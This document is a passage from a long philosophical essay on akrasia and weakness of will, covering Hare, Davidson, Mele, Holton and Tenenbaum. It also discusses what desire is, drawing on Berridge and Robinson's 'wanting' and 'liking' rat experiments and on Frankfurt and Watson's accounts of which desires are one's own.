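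If the conclusion is false, at least one of the steps must be false too. The steps most likely to be false are those that assume a thing always does what it is for. An alarm clock's function is to get people out of bed, but people sometimes stay in bed while it rings. Similarly, the function of evaluative judgements could be to guide conduct even if they don't always succeed, and a person could sincerely tell himself to go home and then not go.

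Hare thought that anyone who rejected his view would have to give up the connection between judgement and action altogether. It would then be no odder to think an act the best one available and not do it than to think a stone the roundest on the beach and pick up a different one. His opponents do face this danger. The philosopher Michael Bratman observed that if the connection is given up, working out what it would be best to do is no more closely related to deciding what to do than working out what it would be chic to do. Someone who cared about the best option would take it into account, and someone who didn't could ignore it. Neither Hare's view nor this one fits Ben, who treats his verdict as settling what he should do and then doesn't do it.

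### Davidson's two judgements

Davidson's solution keeps all three claims. P2 is about judging one action better than another, while his definition of akrasia is about judging one action better *all things considered*, and he argued that these are different judgements.

To see the difference, start with the reasons one at a time. Ben might think that in light of tomorrow's early start, going home is better than staying, and that in light of the good company, staying is better than going home. He hasn't contradicted himself. Each judgement says only which way a certain consideration points, much as a falling barometer points to rain and a red sky in the evening to a dry day. Davidson writes such a judgement as relative to a reason *r*:

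in light of *r*, *a* is better than *b*.

When *r* includes everything Ben thinks relevant, the judgement is his all-things-considered judgement. It is still relative to *r*, and it doesn't logically entail the unconditional judgement that *a* is better than *b*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Hercule Poirot, who can think that all the evidence he has seen points on balance to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard is guilty, because he may want more evidence first.

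On Davidson's account, P1 and P2 concern unconditional judgements, and the akratic person never makes an unconditional judgement in favour of the option he rejects. *Akrasia*, a lecture handout by the philosopher Richard Holton (2009), gives the example of someone who eats a cake that is bad for her health. Relative to everything she knows, not eating it is best. But she bases her unconditional judgement only on how delicious the cake is, so she concludes that eating it is best and acts on that.

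She violates what Davidson calls the principle of continence, which tells people to do what they judge best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons. This makes her irrational, although she doesn't contradict herself. Davidson modelled the principle on the rule that people should believe whichever hypothesis the total evidence supports. Her reason for eating the cake is that it is delicious, but she could give no reason for eating it despite everything she thinks counts against it. Davidson therefore thought that akratic people can't fully make sense of what they are doing.

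Bratman devised a case to test this. Sam is depressed and well into a bottle of wine, though he has to be up early tomorrow with a clear head. A friend points out that Sam's reasons for abstaining are clearly stronger than his reasons for drinking, and asks how he can have thought it best to drink. Sam replies that he isn't stupid enough to have thought that. He thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway.

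If Davidson is right, Sam must be wrong about his own mind. Sam can think that his reasons on the whole favour abstaining, but he can't also think that abstaining is better, since by P2 he would then want to abstain more, and by P1 he would abstain. Nothing in the story suggests that he stopped short of that second judgement. Poirot holds back from his conclusion because more evidence might turn up, but Sam isn't waiting for anything. He has reached a conclusion as plainly as anyone can, and he is drinking anyway. To insist that "it would be best to abstain" must express a conditional judgement because Sam is drinking is to argue as Hare does, from what a person did to what he can have thought.

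Holton's handout describes Davidson's unconditional judgements as equivalent to intentions, which explains why nobody acts against them. It also means that an observer could work out Ben's unconditional judgement just from what he intentionally does. Such a judgement seems closer to a revealed preference than to what Ben would call his opinion, but the puzzle was about his opinion. *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (*Mind*, 1980) argues that Davidson only rephrases the problem, and it recommends giving up P2 instead.

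### Mele on the force of a want

Alfred Mele also rejects P2. In a 1987 book, he argued that how strongly a want moves someone need not match how highly she values its object. One reason is that a want can grow stronger as its object gets closer. The thought of a third drink hardly moves Ben at noon, but it moves him a great deal at nine, when the bar is a few feet away, even though he doesn't think the drink would be any better. Michael Stocker had made a similar point in 1979, when he argued that mood, energy and interest affect whether people are motivated to pursue what they value.

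Without P2, P1 and P3 are compatible. Sam judges that abstaining is better, but he wants to drink more than he wants to abstain, so he drinks. We no longer have to suppose that he is mistaken about his own judgement.

But this makes it harder to see how Sam's action is free. If the force of a want can be far out of line with what the agent values, she might be horrified by the idea of doing something and find herself doing it anyway. That sounds like compulsion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Sarah Buss and Sergio Tenenbaum have raised this worry against accounts like Mele's. *Making Sense of Akrasia* asks why a person should count such an action as her own when it comes from a power that can thwart her considered judgement like an alien force. This gives Hare some support, because the akratic person now looks a lot like Medea.

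I don't think a desire is irresistible just because it is stronger than the agent's other desires. Suppose Ben wants a third drink more than he wants to leave, but would leave if the barman asked £15 for it or if his sister walked in. He is in a different condition from a man who would order the drink whatever it cost and whoever was watching. We can predict what someone will do from the relative strength of their desires, but to judge whether they were helpless, we also need to know what would have changed their course. This won't sort every case neatly, since people with serious addictions often drink less when prices rise.

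*Making Sense of Akrasia* argues that both sides model all intentional action on action guided by deliberation, so that anything else looks involuntary. Yet much of what people do involves no deliberation. A father picks up his daughter when she holds out her arms, or takes the keys on his way out because his wife asked him to, without stopping to reflect. These actions are skilled, spontaneous and plainly his. Perhaps akratic actions are of this kind. This fits some nights at the pub quite well, when the barman raises an eyebrow and Ben nods before he has thought about it. It seems to fit Sam less well, since he thinks and talks about his drinking while he drinks.

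Mele's critics also complain that without P2 akrasia may not seem strange enough, and Joseph's choice becomes as ordinary as Julie's. The best answer is probably to weaken P2 rather than drop it. People who judge one thing better than another normally want it more, and someone whose judgements never affected what he did would hardly seem to be an agent of the usual kind. If the link normally holds, its failure in Joseph's case needs explaining, while passing over the roundest stone does not. "Normally" is vague, and making it precise would take a good deal of psychology, but the weaker P2 is enough to stop the three claims from contradicting each other.

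### The choice for a behavioural theory

Suppose an economist defines "wants *a* more than *b*" as "would choose *a* over *b* when she believes that both are open to her". P1 is then true by definition. P2 becomes the claim that anyone who judges *a* better than *b* would choose *a* over *b*, and P3 is the claim that people sometimes don't. The economist can't soften this conflict by distinguishing the force of a want from the value of its object, and so has to choose between P2 and P3.

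She can keep P2 only if she denies akrasia, as Hare did. To accept akrasia, she must separate judgement from preference and say that Ben prefers the third drink even though he judges it worse. This position is consistent and fits the narrow behaviourism that Beck described.

Giving people what they prefer is appealing partly because we expect them to agree, on the whole, that it was best. An economist who separates preference from judgement can't take that agreement for granted. A pub that opens later satisfies Ben's preference for a third drink, but Ben may think that it has made his life worse. To recommend longer opening hours on the basis of his choices, she would have to show that they are a better guide than his judgement, which doesn't follow from her definition of preference. They may be a better guide, since his judgement can be mistaken, and the philosopher Nomy Arpaly has argued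 that acting against one's judgement is sometimes even rational.

Treating preferences as mental states rather than as patterns of choice leaves the same dilemma. Hausman's view that nobody with true beliefs chooses against her total ranking amounts to P1. If Ben's total ranking is the same thing as his verdict, P2 holds too and akrasia is impossible. If it isn't, preferences in Hausman's sense are as detached from judgement as preferences in the economist's sense.

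### The view that the akratic person is lying

Some people deny akrasia more bluntly than Hare does. Swift suggests in a blog post that people who complain of akrasia may be showing that their real preferences differ from the ones they claim. "You do what you choose to do," Swift writes, so anyone who isn't doing what she claims to want is lying, certainly to others and probably to herself. The forum commenter who regarded smokers' talk of quitting as a ritual to protect their reputations had much the same idea.

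People choose what they intentionally do, but that alone doesn't show that Ben is lying. If "real preferences" means what he would choose, Ben never claimed that he really prefers going home, and he admits that he always stays. He said that going home would be *best*, and a definition of "preference" can't make that statement insincere. If "real preferences" means something else, such as what he values or would endorse, his choices reveal it only if people always choose what they value, which is the claim in dispute.

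Swift quotes a commenter who objected that he had often done easy, instantly rewarding things that he enjoyed less than activities that took more effort or were rewarding only later. That at least counts against the simple explanation that procrastinators get more pleasure than they admit. Swift answers that a person's situation strongly influences her preferences, which is why the methods that work against akrasia tend to involve managing the situation. Dieters clear the house of snacks, for example, and smokers avoid the cues that used to make them smoke. This is sensible advice, but it is hard to reconcile with the charge of lying. If a dieter prefers on Saturday morning to have no biscuits in the house, and on Saturday night prefers to eat biscuits, what she said in the morning was true when she said it.

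A more careful sceptic would drop the accusation and suppose that people briefly change their minds. Tenenbaum takes this possibility seriously in *Akrasia and Irrationality*. Philosophers tend to assume that the akratic person would sincerely agree that she is doing the worse thing, but he asks why her agreement should be better evidence of what she thinks than her behaviour is. She might be confused or deceiving herself, or she might judge the act best only while doing it and regret it afterwards. George Ainslie's work on how people's rankings shift as a reward gets closer would support this last possibility. The sceptic may also have an answer to the reply that akrasia could be common even if nobody could ever detect it, since what a person judges may partly depend on which judgements best explain what she does.

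Tenenbaum answers with the case of a divorce lawyer whose famous client has told him some racy stories about her marriage. He knows that repeating them would be unfair to her and could end his career, and he has resisted the temptation many times. At a party where everyone is gossiping, he tells one, and immediately thinks that he has done something tremendously stupid.

To avoid calling this akrasia, we would have to say that the lawyer gave up a stable, well-founded judgement for reasons he could easily tell were bad, then went back to it as soon as he had finished the story, without learning anything new either time. This explanation is more complicated, and it doesn't make the lawyer any more reasonable, because, as Tenenbaum says, changing his mind in this way would be at least as irrational as acting against his judgement.

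This reply seems strong to me, but only for people like the lawyer, whose judgements are well grounded and stay the same before and after they act. It also applies to Ben, who reaches the same verdict every night and repeats it to his sister the next day. It is much weaker for someone who announces each January that she must learn Italian and then never thinks about it again, and Swift may well be right about her.

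### Holton on broken resolutions

Most philosophers have used "weakness of will" as another name for akrasia. In 1999 Holton argued that the two are different. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003) he imagines a man who is convinced that he should give up meat but goes on eating it. The man is akratic. If he has repeatedly vowed to give it up and always succumbs to a rare steak, he is also weak-willed. If instead he cheerfully admits that he is inconsistent, and says that he has never had any intention of giving up meat and never will, Holton thinks there is something wrong with him, but not weakness of will.

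The cheerful carnivore lacks a *resolution*, an intention formed partly to defeat contrary inclinations one expects to have later. Somebody who plans to eat at one restaurant and then fancies another is at worst fickle, but somebody who resolves in the morning to work all evening because she knows she will be tempted not to, and then gives in to that temptation, is weak-willed. Holton adds that the revision must be unreasonable. If a person resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like, and drinks after one because the thirst is far worse than he expected, he is not being weak-willed, and it would be stubborn of him to carry on. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Holton's 2009 book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, quotes the resulting definition of weakness of will as the unreasonable revision of a resolution in response to the very inclinations it was meant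 to defeat.

Ben usually shows both failings, since he resolves each morning to leave after two drinks and still thinks he should leave as he orders the third. But if the second drink on Friday leads him to conclude that he has been too hard on himself and that staying is best, he isn't akratic, because he acts on his judgement at the time, though he has still broken his resolution. The philosopher Alison McIntyre thinks that changing one's mind in this way is usually worse, if anything, than giving in while still thinking one shouldn't, because someone who knows he is failing has at least not rationalised the failure.

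A person can also be strong-willed in acting against their best judgement, a possibility Yao explores in *Strong-willed Akrasia*. For example, a woman might resolve never to speak to her brother again, come to think that she ought to forgive him, and still hold firm whenever she feels like calling him.

Mele's objection to Holton was about what "weakness of will" ordinarily means. He thinks that people display it either by acting against their judgement or by acting against a resolution, and he asked students what they thought. May and Holton (2010) describe the results in *What in the world is weakness of will?* When Mele asked for a definition, about 15 per cent of the students mentioned doing something one believes one shouldn't do, and only one student mentioned doing something one had decided not to do. Asked to choose between the two descriptions, 49 per cent chose the one about belief,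 33 per cent chose the one about decision, and the rest chose neither. Mele also told them about Joe, who believes it would be best to quit smoking but never decides to. Eighty per cent agreed that Joe displays some weakness of will.

May and Holton found weaknesses in the study of Joe, which seems to count against Holton's view. Joe says that he will have to psych himself up to decide, so readers may have thought that he had resolved to decide and then broke that resolution. It is also easy to agree that someone shows *some* weakness of will. When Mele asked whether Joe does *not* display any, only 58 per cent disagreed, though one would expect about 80 per cent again. May and Holton ran their own experiments, using stories that varied whether characters broke a resolution and whether they acted against their judgement. In one, a dieter gives in to a box of doughnuts against both his judgement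 and his plan. In another, a Victorian wife begins an affair that she has planned all along but thinks wrong and likely to be disastrous.

They concluded that neither Mele nor Holton was quite right. People apply the phrase "weakness of will" more readily when an action has more of several features. These include going against one's judgement, breaking a resolution and being morally bad, but neither of the first two is enough by itself. Holton conceded that he had been rash to claim the ordinary phrase for his own notion. He could still keep his distinction between breaking a resolution and acting against one's judgement, since it doesn't depend on what either is called.

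Tenenbaum's deeper objection is that breaking a resolution isn't irrational in itself. He imagines a man with anorexic tendencies who resolves to eat no more desserts. When somebody serves him one, he reconsiders, decides that he should enjoy himself more, and eats it. He was right to change his mind. Holton can agree, since he only condemns unreasonable revisions. But Tenenbaum thinks that when a revision *is* irrational, the fault is still acting against one's better judgement. The man at the bar has judged that he shouldn't trust his thinking when there is a drink in front of him, and he acts against *that* judgement. This is convincing as long as he still holds it. If the drink has led him to abandon that judgement too, he isn't acting against anything he now thinks, and Holton's notion seems to be the one that fits. Drawing on Aristotle, *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* (2019)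 treats akrasia as the central failure and a broken resolution as a failed attempt to deal with it, which is a fair description of Ben's mornings.

Holton's work on resolutions also challenges P1. A smoker wants to give up soon, but whenever someone offers her a cigarette, she wants it more than she wants to refuse it. One more cigarette is always compatible with giving up soon, so if she acts on her strongest desire she will never stop. Yet people like her do stop. One could say that she also wants to be someone who keeps resolutions, and that this desire was the strongest. Holton replies that keeping a resolution feels like effort, not like one desire beating another. People resisting an inclination also show physical signs of effort, such as a raised pulse and blood pressure. He concludes that willpower is a separate faculty, which can keep someone to her resolution even when the contrary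 desire is strong.

If he is right, the smoker can want the cigarette more and still intentionally refuse it, and P1 is false. An economist who defines wanting more as choosing has to say that she wanted to refuse more, because she refused. Both he and the economist can predict the refusal, but the economist's description is the same for a smoker who holds out with great effort and one who no longer cares for cigarettes.

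### What a record over time could detect

A long record of choices is better suited to finding broken resolutions than to finding akrasia. Ben's receipts matched Tom's, and more receipts wouldn't have helped, because akrasia is a conflict between a choice and a judgement, and receipts record only the choice.

A resolution comes before the temptation, so it has time to affect what someone does. Suppose that on Monday morning Ben gives his bank card to his sister and asks her to keep it until the weekend. On Monday evening he gets it back and walks to the pub. He does the same on Tuesday and Wednesday. An observer who knows nothing about his thoughts can see that he goes to some trouble to make an arrangement each morning and undo it each evening. Tom, who likes three drinks and thinks three is right, has no reason to do any of this.

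Even so, the record shows only that Ben reversed a plan. As with the money left at home, the observer has to assume something about his motive before she can call the plan a resolution. To call the reversal weak, she has to judge it unreasonable, so she needs to know whether anything had happened to justify it, such as a friend arriving unexpectedly from abroad. Holton includes that judgement in his definition, so no list of choices could settle whether the reversal was weak. Many resolutions also leave no trace, because people make them silently and break them the same evening. And if Ben fetches the card every night, the record can't show whether he still thinks, on his way to the pub, that he ought to be going home.

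## Felt desire: wanting, liking and valuing

When Ben comes for his card, his sister could ask him what he wants. He might say that he is dying for a drink, that he doesn't much fancy one but is going anyway, or that he wishes he could stay at home. His receipts would look the same in each case. The experience of wanting might show what he wants when his choices don't, but one difficulty is that people use the word "want" for several different things, and some of them don't feel like anything.

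### Four things people call desire

When Ana says that she wants to stay in, she may mean that she feels an urge to. She may mean that she will stay in unless something prevents her, which is a disposition to act. She may mean that she expects to enjoy the evening. Or she may mean that staying in is the best thing to do, which is an evaluation. All four often occur together. Someone who sits down hungry to a meal she has looked forward to feels the urge, expects the pleasure, sees no reason not to eat, and eats.

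On Ana's evenings, urges, expected pleasure, judgements about what is best and dispositions to act do not always occur together. She often knows beforehand that the sofa will bore her, so she can feel the urge to stay there without expecting to enjoy it or thinking it best. She swam at school and expects she would enjoy the gym's pool once she was in it, but at seven o'clock she feels no urge to swim. She thinks she should go to the gym but feels no urge to do that either. If she would go whenever a friend was waiting, however disinclined she felt, then she also has a disposition to go without an urge to.

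Addiction separates wanting, liking and valuing further. Carl used cocaine for years and has been off it for eight months. Passing his old dealer's flat, he feels a craving so strong that he has to stop walking. He doesn't expect to enjoy the drug much, he thinks taking it would be a disaster, and he goes home without it. Other people expect pleasure without feeling an urge. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, mention flight attendants who smoke but typically feel no craving on a long flight until it is nearly over, presumably because cigarettes aren't available on a plane. Even mid-flight, they would probably agree that a cigarette would be pleasant.

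People can act to get something without feeling any desire for it. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too small to produce any pleasure or measurable change in heart function. The users said both buttons were worthless and insisted they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a tiny dose of morphine that they took to be a placebo, though they wouldn't work for a real placebo.

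Here people's choices showed something that introspection missed, and an observer who relied only on their reports would have predicted the wrong button. If wanting is always a feeling, these people didn't want the cocaine. The word can be used that way, but then what people feel can't fully explain what they pursue.

### Schroeder on the reward system

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder thinks that urges, actions and pleasures are normally effects of desire, not the desire itself. In a 2004 book he identified desire with a state of the brain's reward system. On his definition, which the philosopher Julia Haas quotes in the Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, to desire something for its own sake is to use one's capacity to perceive it or think of it in a way that makes it a reward. A reward in this technical sense is whatever sets off a certain learning signal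 in the brain that makes the creature more likely to repeat what led to the reward, and it needn't be pleasant.

Suppose a doctor tells Ana that her heart is in better shape than it was last year. If the news sets off that signal, then on Schroeder's account she wants to be fit, even if she feels little and has stayed in every evening. The same state would normally also make her glad and get her moving, just as measles normally causes a rash. But someone can have measles without a rash, and people do seem to have desires without the usual effects. For example, a father who wants his daughter to get a job entirely without his help can't act to bring that about.

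Schroeder's theory explains why the things people call desire can occur separately, and it gives an observer another source of evidence besides choices and reports. An awkward consequence is that if Ana's reward system doesn't respond to the doctor's news, she doesn't want to be fit for its own sake, although she judges every evening that she should exercise and has paid for a year of it. She may want fitness only as a means to something else, or she may be wrong about herself. But it seems at least as likely that Schroeder has defined one important thing people mean by "want" and left out another, her evaluation.

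Haas would go further and replace talk of desire with talk of reward and value, where value is the total future reward that someone can expect from a situation. She describes three brain systems that estimate value. One reacts automatically to attractive and unpleasant things, one relies on habit, and one deliberates by comparing possible outcomes. The system with the highest expected accuracy in the situation takes control, whichever action it favours. Davidson's man in bed works out by deliberation that he should stay there, but habit has been a reliable guide to brushing his teeth for years, so the habit system takes control and he gets up. This explanation does not require him to feel any desire.

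Haas's explanation of Austin's second helping of ice cream is less convincing. She suggests that the sight of the dessert makes him stop considering the alternatives, so that eating it is the only option he has left. But the puzzle was how he could eat it while judging it better to abstain, and if he has stopped considering the alternatives, it is unclear that he still makes that judgement.

### "Wanting" and "liking"

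Since the late 1980s the psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued that the brain produces the pull of a reward and the enjoyment of it by different means. They call the pull *incentive salience*, or "wanting" in quotation marks, and the enjoyment "liking". Incentive salience makes a reward, or a cue for one such as the smell of coffee, catch people's attention and attract them. Berridge (2018) uses the quotation marks to distinguish these underlying processes from conscious feelings, which often accompany them but don't have to. In this sense, the cocaine users who pressed the button for a drug they couldn't detect "wanted" it without consciously wanting it.

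Berridge and Aldridge relate this to a distinction that Daniel Kahneman and two colleagues drew between kinds of utility. Predicted utility is how good someone expects an outcome to be, experienced utility is how good it is when it comes, and remembered utility is how good it seems afterwards. Decision utility is the weight the outcome has in their choice. Berridge and Aldridge treat incentive salience as a form of decision utility. Revealed preference also concerns decision utility, so if they are right, the economist's utility function for Ben may partly describe how strongly the bar attracts him. That attraction does not show how much he enjoys the third drink.

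To show that "wanting" and "liking" are distinct, researchers need to measure them separately. They used to infer that an animal liked a food if it chose the food, ate a lot of it or worked to get it. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, object that this assumes animals always "want" rewards exactly as much as they "like" them. Researchers who make that assumption can't use these behaviours to test it.

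The researchers measure "liking" by facial reactions to taste. Human babies react differently to sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born. Rats stick out their tongues rhythmically and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and they gape and shake their heads when they taste bitter quinine. The researchers run a millilitre of solution into a rat's mouth through a fixed tube over one minute, film the rat from below and count these reactions in slow motion. The rat doesn't have to choose or do anything to get the taste, so its reaction doesn't depend on how much it "wants" the taste.

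### Rats without dopamine

Journalists still often call dopamine, a chemical messenger, the brain's pleasure chemical. If it produced pleasure, an animal without it should get none from sugar. Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a poison that destroys dopamine neurons. Rats in this condition can walk, chew and swallow, but they starve even with food in front of them unless fed by tube. The researchers analysed the 12 rats that ate nothing voluntarily throughout the tests, which ended 17 days after surgery. Eight had lost more than 98 per cent of the dopamine in the neostriatum, a region involved in movement and reward. Three had lost more than 99 per cent both there and in the nucleus accumbens, another region central to reward.

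The 12 rats showed as many signs of "liking" sugar as healthy rats did, and these signs increased with the strength of the solution. They also gaped normally at quinine. The eight rats with severe losses in the neostriatum showed more "liking" than healthy rats, averaging 5.9 reactions compared with 3.3, though the difference disappeared in the three with the greatest losses overall.

A rat with only a working brainstem also licks at sugar and gapes at quinine, so these reactions could have been reflexes. To check, the researchers gave the rats a new sweet taste and then made them ill with lithium chloride. The rats without dopamine learned to gape at the taste, as healthy rats do. A rat can't learn this with its brainstem alone, so their reactions still reflected some evaluation of the taste beyond a brainstem reflex.

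Only three rats were in the most extreme condition, and nobody knows what any of them felt. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that dopamine produces "liking". Berridge and Robinson also describe the reverse case. Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, makes rats eat avidly, yet their faces show no more "liking" of the food, and if anything more disgust. An observer who measured only how much the rats ate would conclude, apparently wrongly, that the stimulated rats loved their food and that the rats without dopamine had stopped enjoying it.

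### A cue for something disgusting

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) used salt to test the common assumption that we want things because we remember enjoying them. They trained 12 rats with a metal lever that slid out of the wall, making a distinctive sound, just before a solution about three times as salty as seawater ran into their mouths. A lever on the opposite wall came before sugar, and a third was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

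The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that make the body act as if it were short of salt, a state none of them had ever been in. The next day the levers appeared without any solution, so the rats couldn't discover that salt now tasted good. They approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over ten times more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other levers didn't change. When their salt levels recovered, the attraction largely disappeared.

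Robinson and Berridge describe this with a formula. In a simplified form, the pull of a cue is

*V* = *r* + log *κ* + *γV*′,

where *r* is the value the animal has learned to attach to the cue, *κ* reflects its present bodily state, *V*′ is the value of what comes later, and *γ* discounts it for the delay. In the state in which the rat was trained, *κ* is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so only the learned values count. Suppose *r* is −2 and nothing of value comes later. The rat avoids the lever. If a shortage of salt raises log *κ* to 5, the pull becomes 3 and the rat approaches, without having learned anything. Multiplying *r* by *κ* wouldn't work, since a negative number times a positive one stays negative. The formula fits the results only if *κ* is specific to salt, though, because a general increase would also have made the lever that predicted nothing attractive.

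The experiment shows that "wanting" can arise without past enjoyment. Even if Ben has hated every whisky he ever drank, a whisky bottle could still attract him. But the experiment doesn't show "wanting" without "liking", because more than 80 per cent of the rats showed "liking" reactions towards the end of the salt lever's appearances, before they had tasted any salt in their new state.

This result also makes it harder to infer wants from behaviour in general. Robinson and Berridge contrast it with earlier experiments in which salt-starved rats failed to perform actions that would have got them salt until they had tasted it while deprived and found it pleasant. So a rat may be drawn to a lever that signals salt and yet do nothing useful to get salt, and whether it counts as "wanting" salt depends on which behaviour the observer picks.

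### The rod that gives shocks

Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, tried to produce "wanting" in rats for something that hurts. They used a virus to make neurons in the central amygdala, a region that helps to give things emotional importance, respond to light. A metal rod sticking out of the cage wall shocked any rat that touched it. Whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod, a laser stimulated those neurons. Control rats had the same surgery and laser, but their neurons didn't respond to the light.

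The control rats touched the rod once or twice and then kept as far away as they could, often after kicking bedding over it, as rats do with threatening objects. The stimulated rats took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched each time and then came back, and many of them chewed the rod. When the researchers put a barrier in the way, all five rats they tested climbed over it to reach the rod. Stimulated rats also worked to hear a sound they had previously heard near the rod.

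There is evidence against both of the obvious alternatives to "wanting what hurts", as the researchers call it. One is that the laser dulled the pain. But the rats still flinched, and when the researchers turned the laser off, most of them soon began to avoid the rod. In a different set-up, where the rats couldn't escape the shocks, the same stimulation made them more fearful. The other is that the laser itself was pleasant, and the rats put up with the shocks to get it. But only 4 of 19 rats in the shock-rod group worked hard for the laser alone, and a similar rod that triggered the laser without shocks attracted no special interest.

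A follow-up makes the second explanation a little harder to dismiss. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, confirmed the attraction to the rod. Stimulated rats took about 14 shocks a session, against 1.75 for controls. But this time about 60 per cent of the rats worked for the laser by itself, and these rats touched the rod slightly more, though the difference could easily be chance. However, there is better evidence against the explanation, because a rat could have got the laser by sitting close to the rod without touching it, and none did.

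Even so, it isn't clear that the rats wanted shocks. Warlow and colleagues saw some of them briefly hold a paw back from the rod, as if to avoid a shock, before touching it anyway. The researchers distinguish "wanting what hurts" from "wanting to be hurt", and suggest that the rod itself had become fascinating. This raises some difficulty for Schroeder's account, because if a desire is a fairly lasting state of the reward system, an attraction that collapses when the laser is turned off looks more like a temporary pull than a desire for the rod.

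### People, and the critics

Similar findings in people make this relevant to Ben and Carl. In their review, Robinson and Berridge report that lowering people's dopamine reduces how much they say they want rewards but not how much they say they like them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate milkshakes as highly as other people do. Up to 45 per cent of patients on certain drugs that imitate dopamine may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble or shop.

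Robinson and Berridge built on such findings to propose a theory of addiction in which repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people permanently more sensitive to drug cues, so that "wanting" grows while "liking" doesn't. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who became addicted reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and steady. The theory would explain why Carl's craving is so strong outside the dealer's flat, months after any withdrawal symptoms have gone.

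Some critics object that addicts often go on enjoying their drugs. Robinson and Berridge agree, and admit that a figure in their original 1993 paper showing a decline in "liking" helped cause the misunderstanding. Their theory requires only that "wanting" and "liking" can change separately, as when "wanting" rises and "liking" stays level. The reply is fair, but it means that most addicts are less like the rats at the shock rod than the comparison suggests, because they still enjoy what they pursue, even though they pursue it far more than the enjoyment would explain.

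The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls makes a deeper criticism. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents his view that genes specify certain things as goals, and that the same specification makes an animal work for a goal and feel good when it reaches it. He argues that it would be wasteful for evolution to specify each goal twice, so the separation of "wanting" from "liking" is only apparent. This explains well why the two usually occur together, but it doesn't show that drugs or brain damage can't separate them later. Rolls has a point about what the experiments measure, since much of the evidence for "wanting" is that animals approach and nibble a cue, which is much less than pursuing a goal.

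The human studies have a related weakness, because they use the same word for different measures. According to *Altered eating experience during GLP-1 receptor agonist therapy*, some studies of these weight-loss drugs measure immediate craving while others measure how much people think about food, and researchers count both as wanting. In the taste test reported in *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression*, participants initially saw only pictures of the foods. At that stage, people with major depression reported less wanting than other people did, but no less liking. "Liking" must have meant how much they expected to enjoy the food. The result therefore separates a felt urge from an expectation of pleasure, and has little to do with the liking that researchers infer from rats' tongue movements.

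Other critics deny that addiction is ever compulsive, because addicts choose when to take drugs, often resist, and respond to rewards and threats. Robinson and Berridge accept these facts. They compare an addict to a starving person, who can refuse food once or many times but probably not every time. They say this kind of compulsion distorts how people choose, rather than forcing them to act against their choices. The disagreement is partly about the word "compulsive". But if Robinson and Berridge are right, an addict's choices, though really his own, are poor evidence of what he would want without the distortion.

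### Frankfurt and Watson on which desires are one's own

Carl, standing outside the flat, might say that the craving isn't really *him*. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt tried to make sense of such remarks in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). Carl has a first-order desire to take cocaine and another to stay off it. People can also have second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients better, but doesn't want the craving to lead him to take any. Frankfurt cares most about a stronger kind of second-order desire, the second-order volition, in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act.

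Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but wants to act on his desire to abstain. If he takes the drug, the craving moves him against his will, because he has sided with the other desire. A willing addict has the same craving and is happy to act on it. A *wanton* has both first-order desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. All three may take the drug equally often and perhaps have the same cravings, so neither their choices nor their felt urges would reveal the difference that Frankfurt thinks matters.

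Gary Watson replied in "Free Agency" (1975), where he distinguished evaluating something as good from being motivated to pursue it. He pointed out that a second-order volition is just another desire. If Carl can be at odds with his craving, he can presumably also be at odds with his wish not to be moved by it, or not care about that wish. Adding a third-order desire to support the wish raises the same problem. Frankfurt had said that a person can end this regress by identifying decisively with one of his desires, but Watson thought this arbitrary unless something is special about that desire.

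Watson himself holds that valuing makes a want the agent's own. A woman whose baby won't stop screaming in the bath may have a sudden urge to drown it. She sees nothing good in doing so, not even a good that is outweighed. The urge is foreign to her because nothing she values supports it, whether or not she has formed any desire about her desires. Watson adds that people deciding what to do usually ask which action is worth doing, and only then, if at all, which of their desires they want to act on. Carl wants to resist his craving *because* he thinks that staying off cocaine is better.

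This seems right about Carl, and about Ana, who thinks about whether to go to the gym but rarely about her desires. Watson's view also fits the experiments. If a rat's brain can make it seek out painful shocks, a person's brain could plausibly give him urges unrelated to what he values. This offers at least one plausible mechanism for Mele's claim that the strength of a want need not match how highly someone values its object.

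But evaluation isn't always a reliable mark of what is one's own either. Watson himself later conceded that people sometimes wholeheartedly do something they don't judge best, because it is fun or thrilling. It would be odd to call such a person estranged from what she is doing. People can also feel estranged from their own judgements. Suppose that Ana's parents brought her up to think that a quiet evening is a waste of time. She still thinks so, but wishes she didn't and hopes to grow out of it. Frankfurt can describe her easily, whereas Watson has to say either that the judgement is her own after all or that she doesn't really value what she judges best. If he says the second, valuing is more than judging, and he has to explain what else it involves.

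### What the feeling adds to a record of choices

An observer can still learn things from felt desire that receipts don't show. It distinguishes Ben from Tom, and the smoker who holds out with great effort from the one who has lost interest in cigarettes. It also affects what would help. If Ben craves the third drink but barely enjoys it, a drug that weakened the craving would take very little away from him. If the third drink is the best part of his evening, the same drug would take away something he enjoys, even if he is right that he should go home. His sister can't work out which is true from his choices, but she might find out by asking him.

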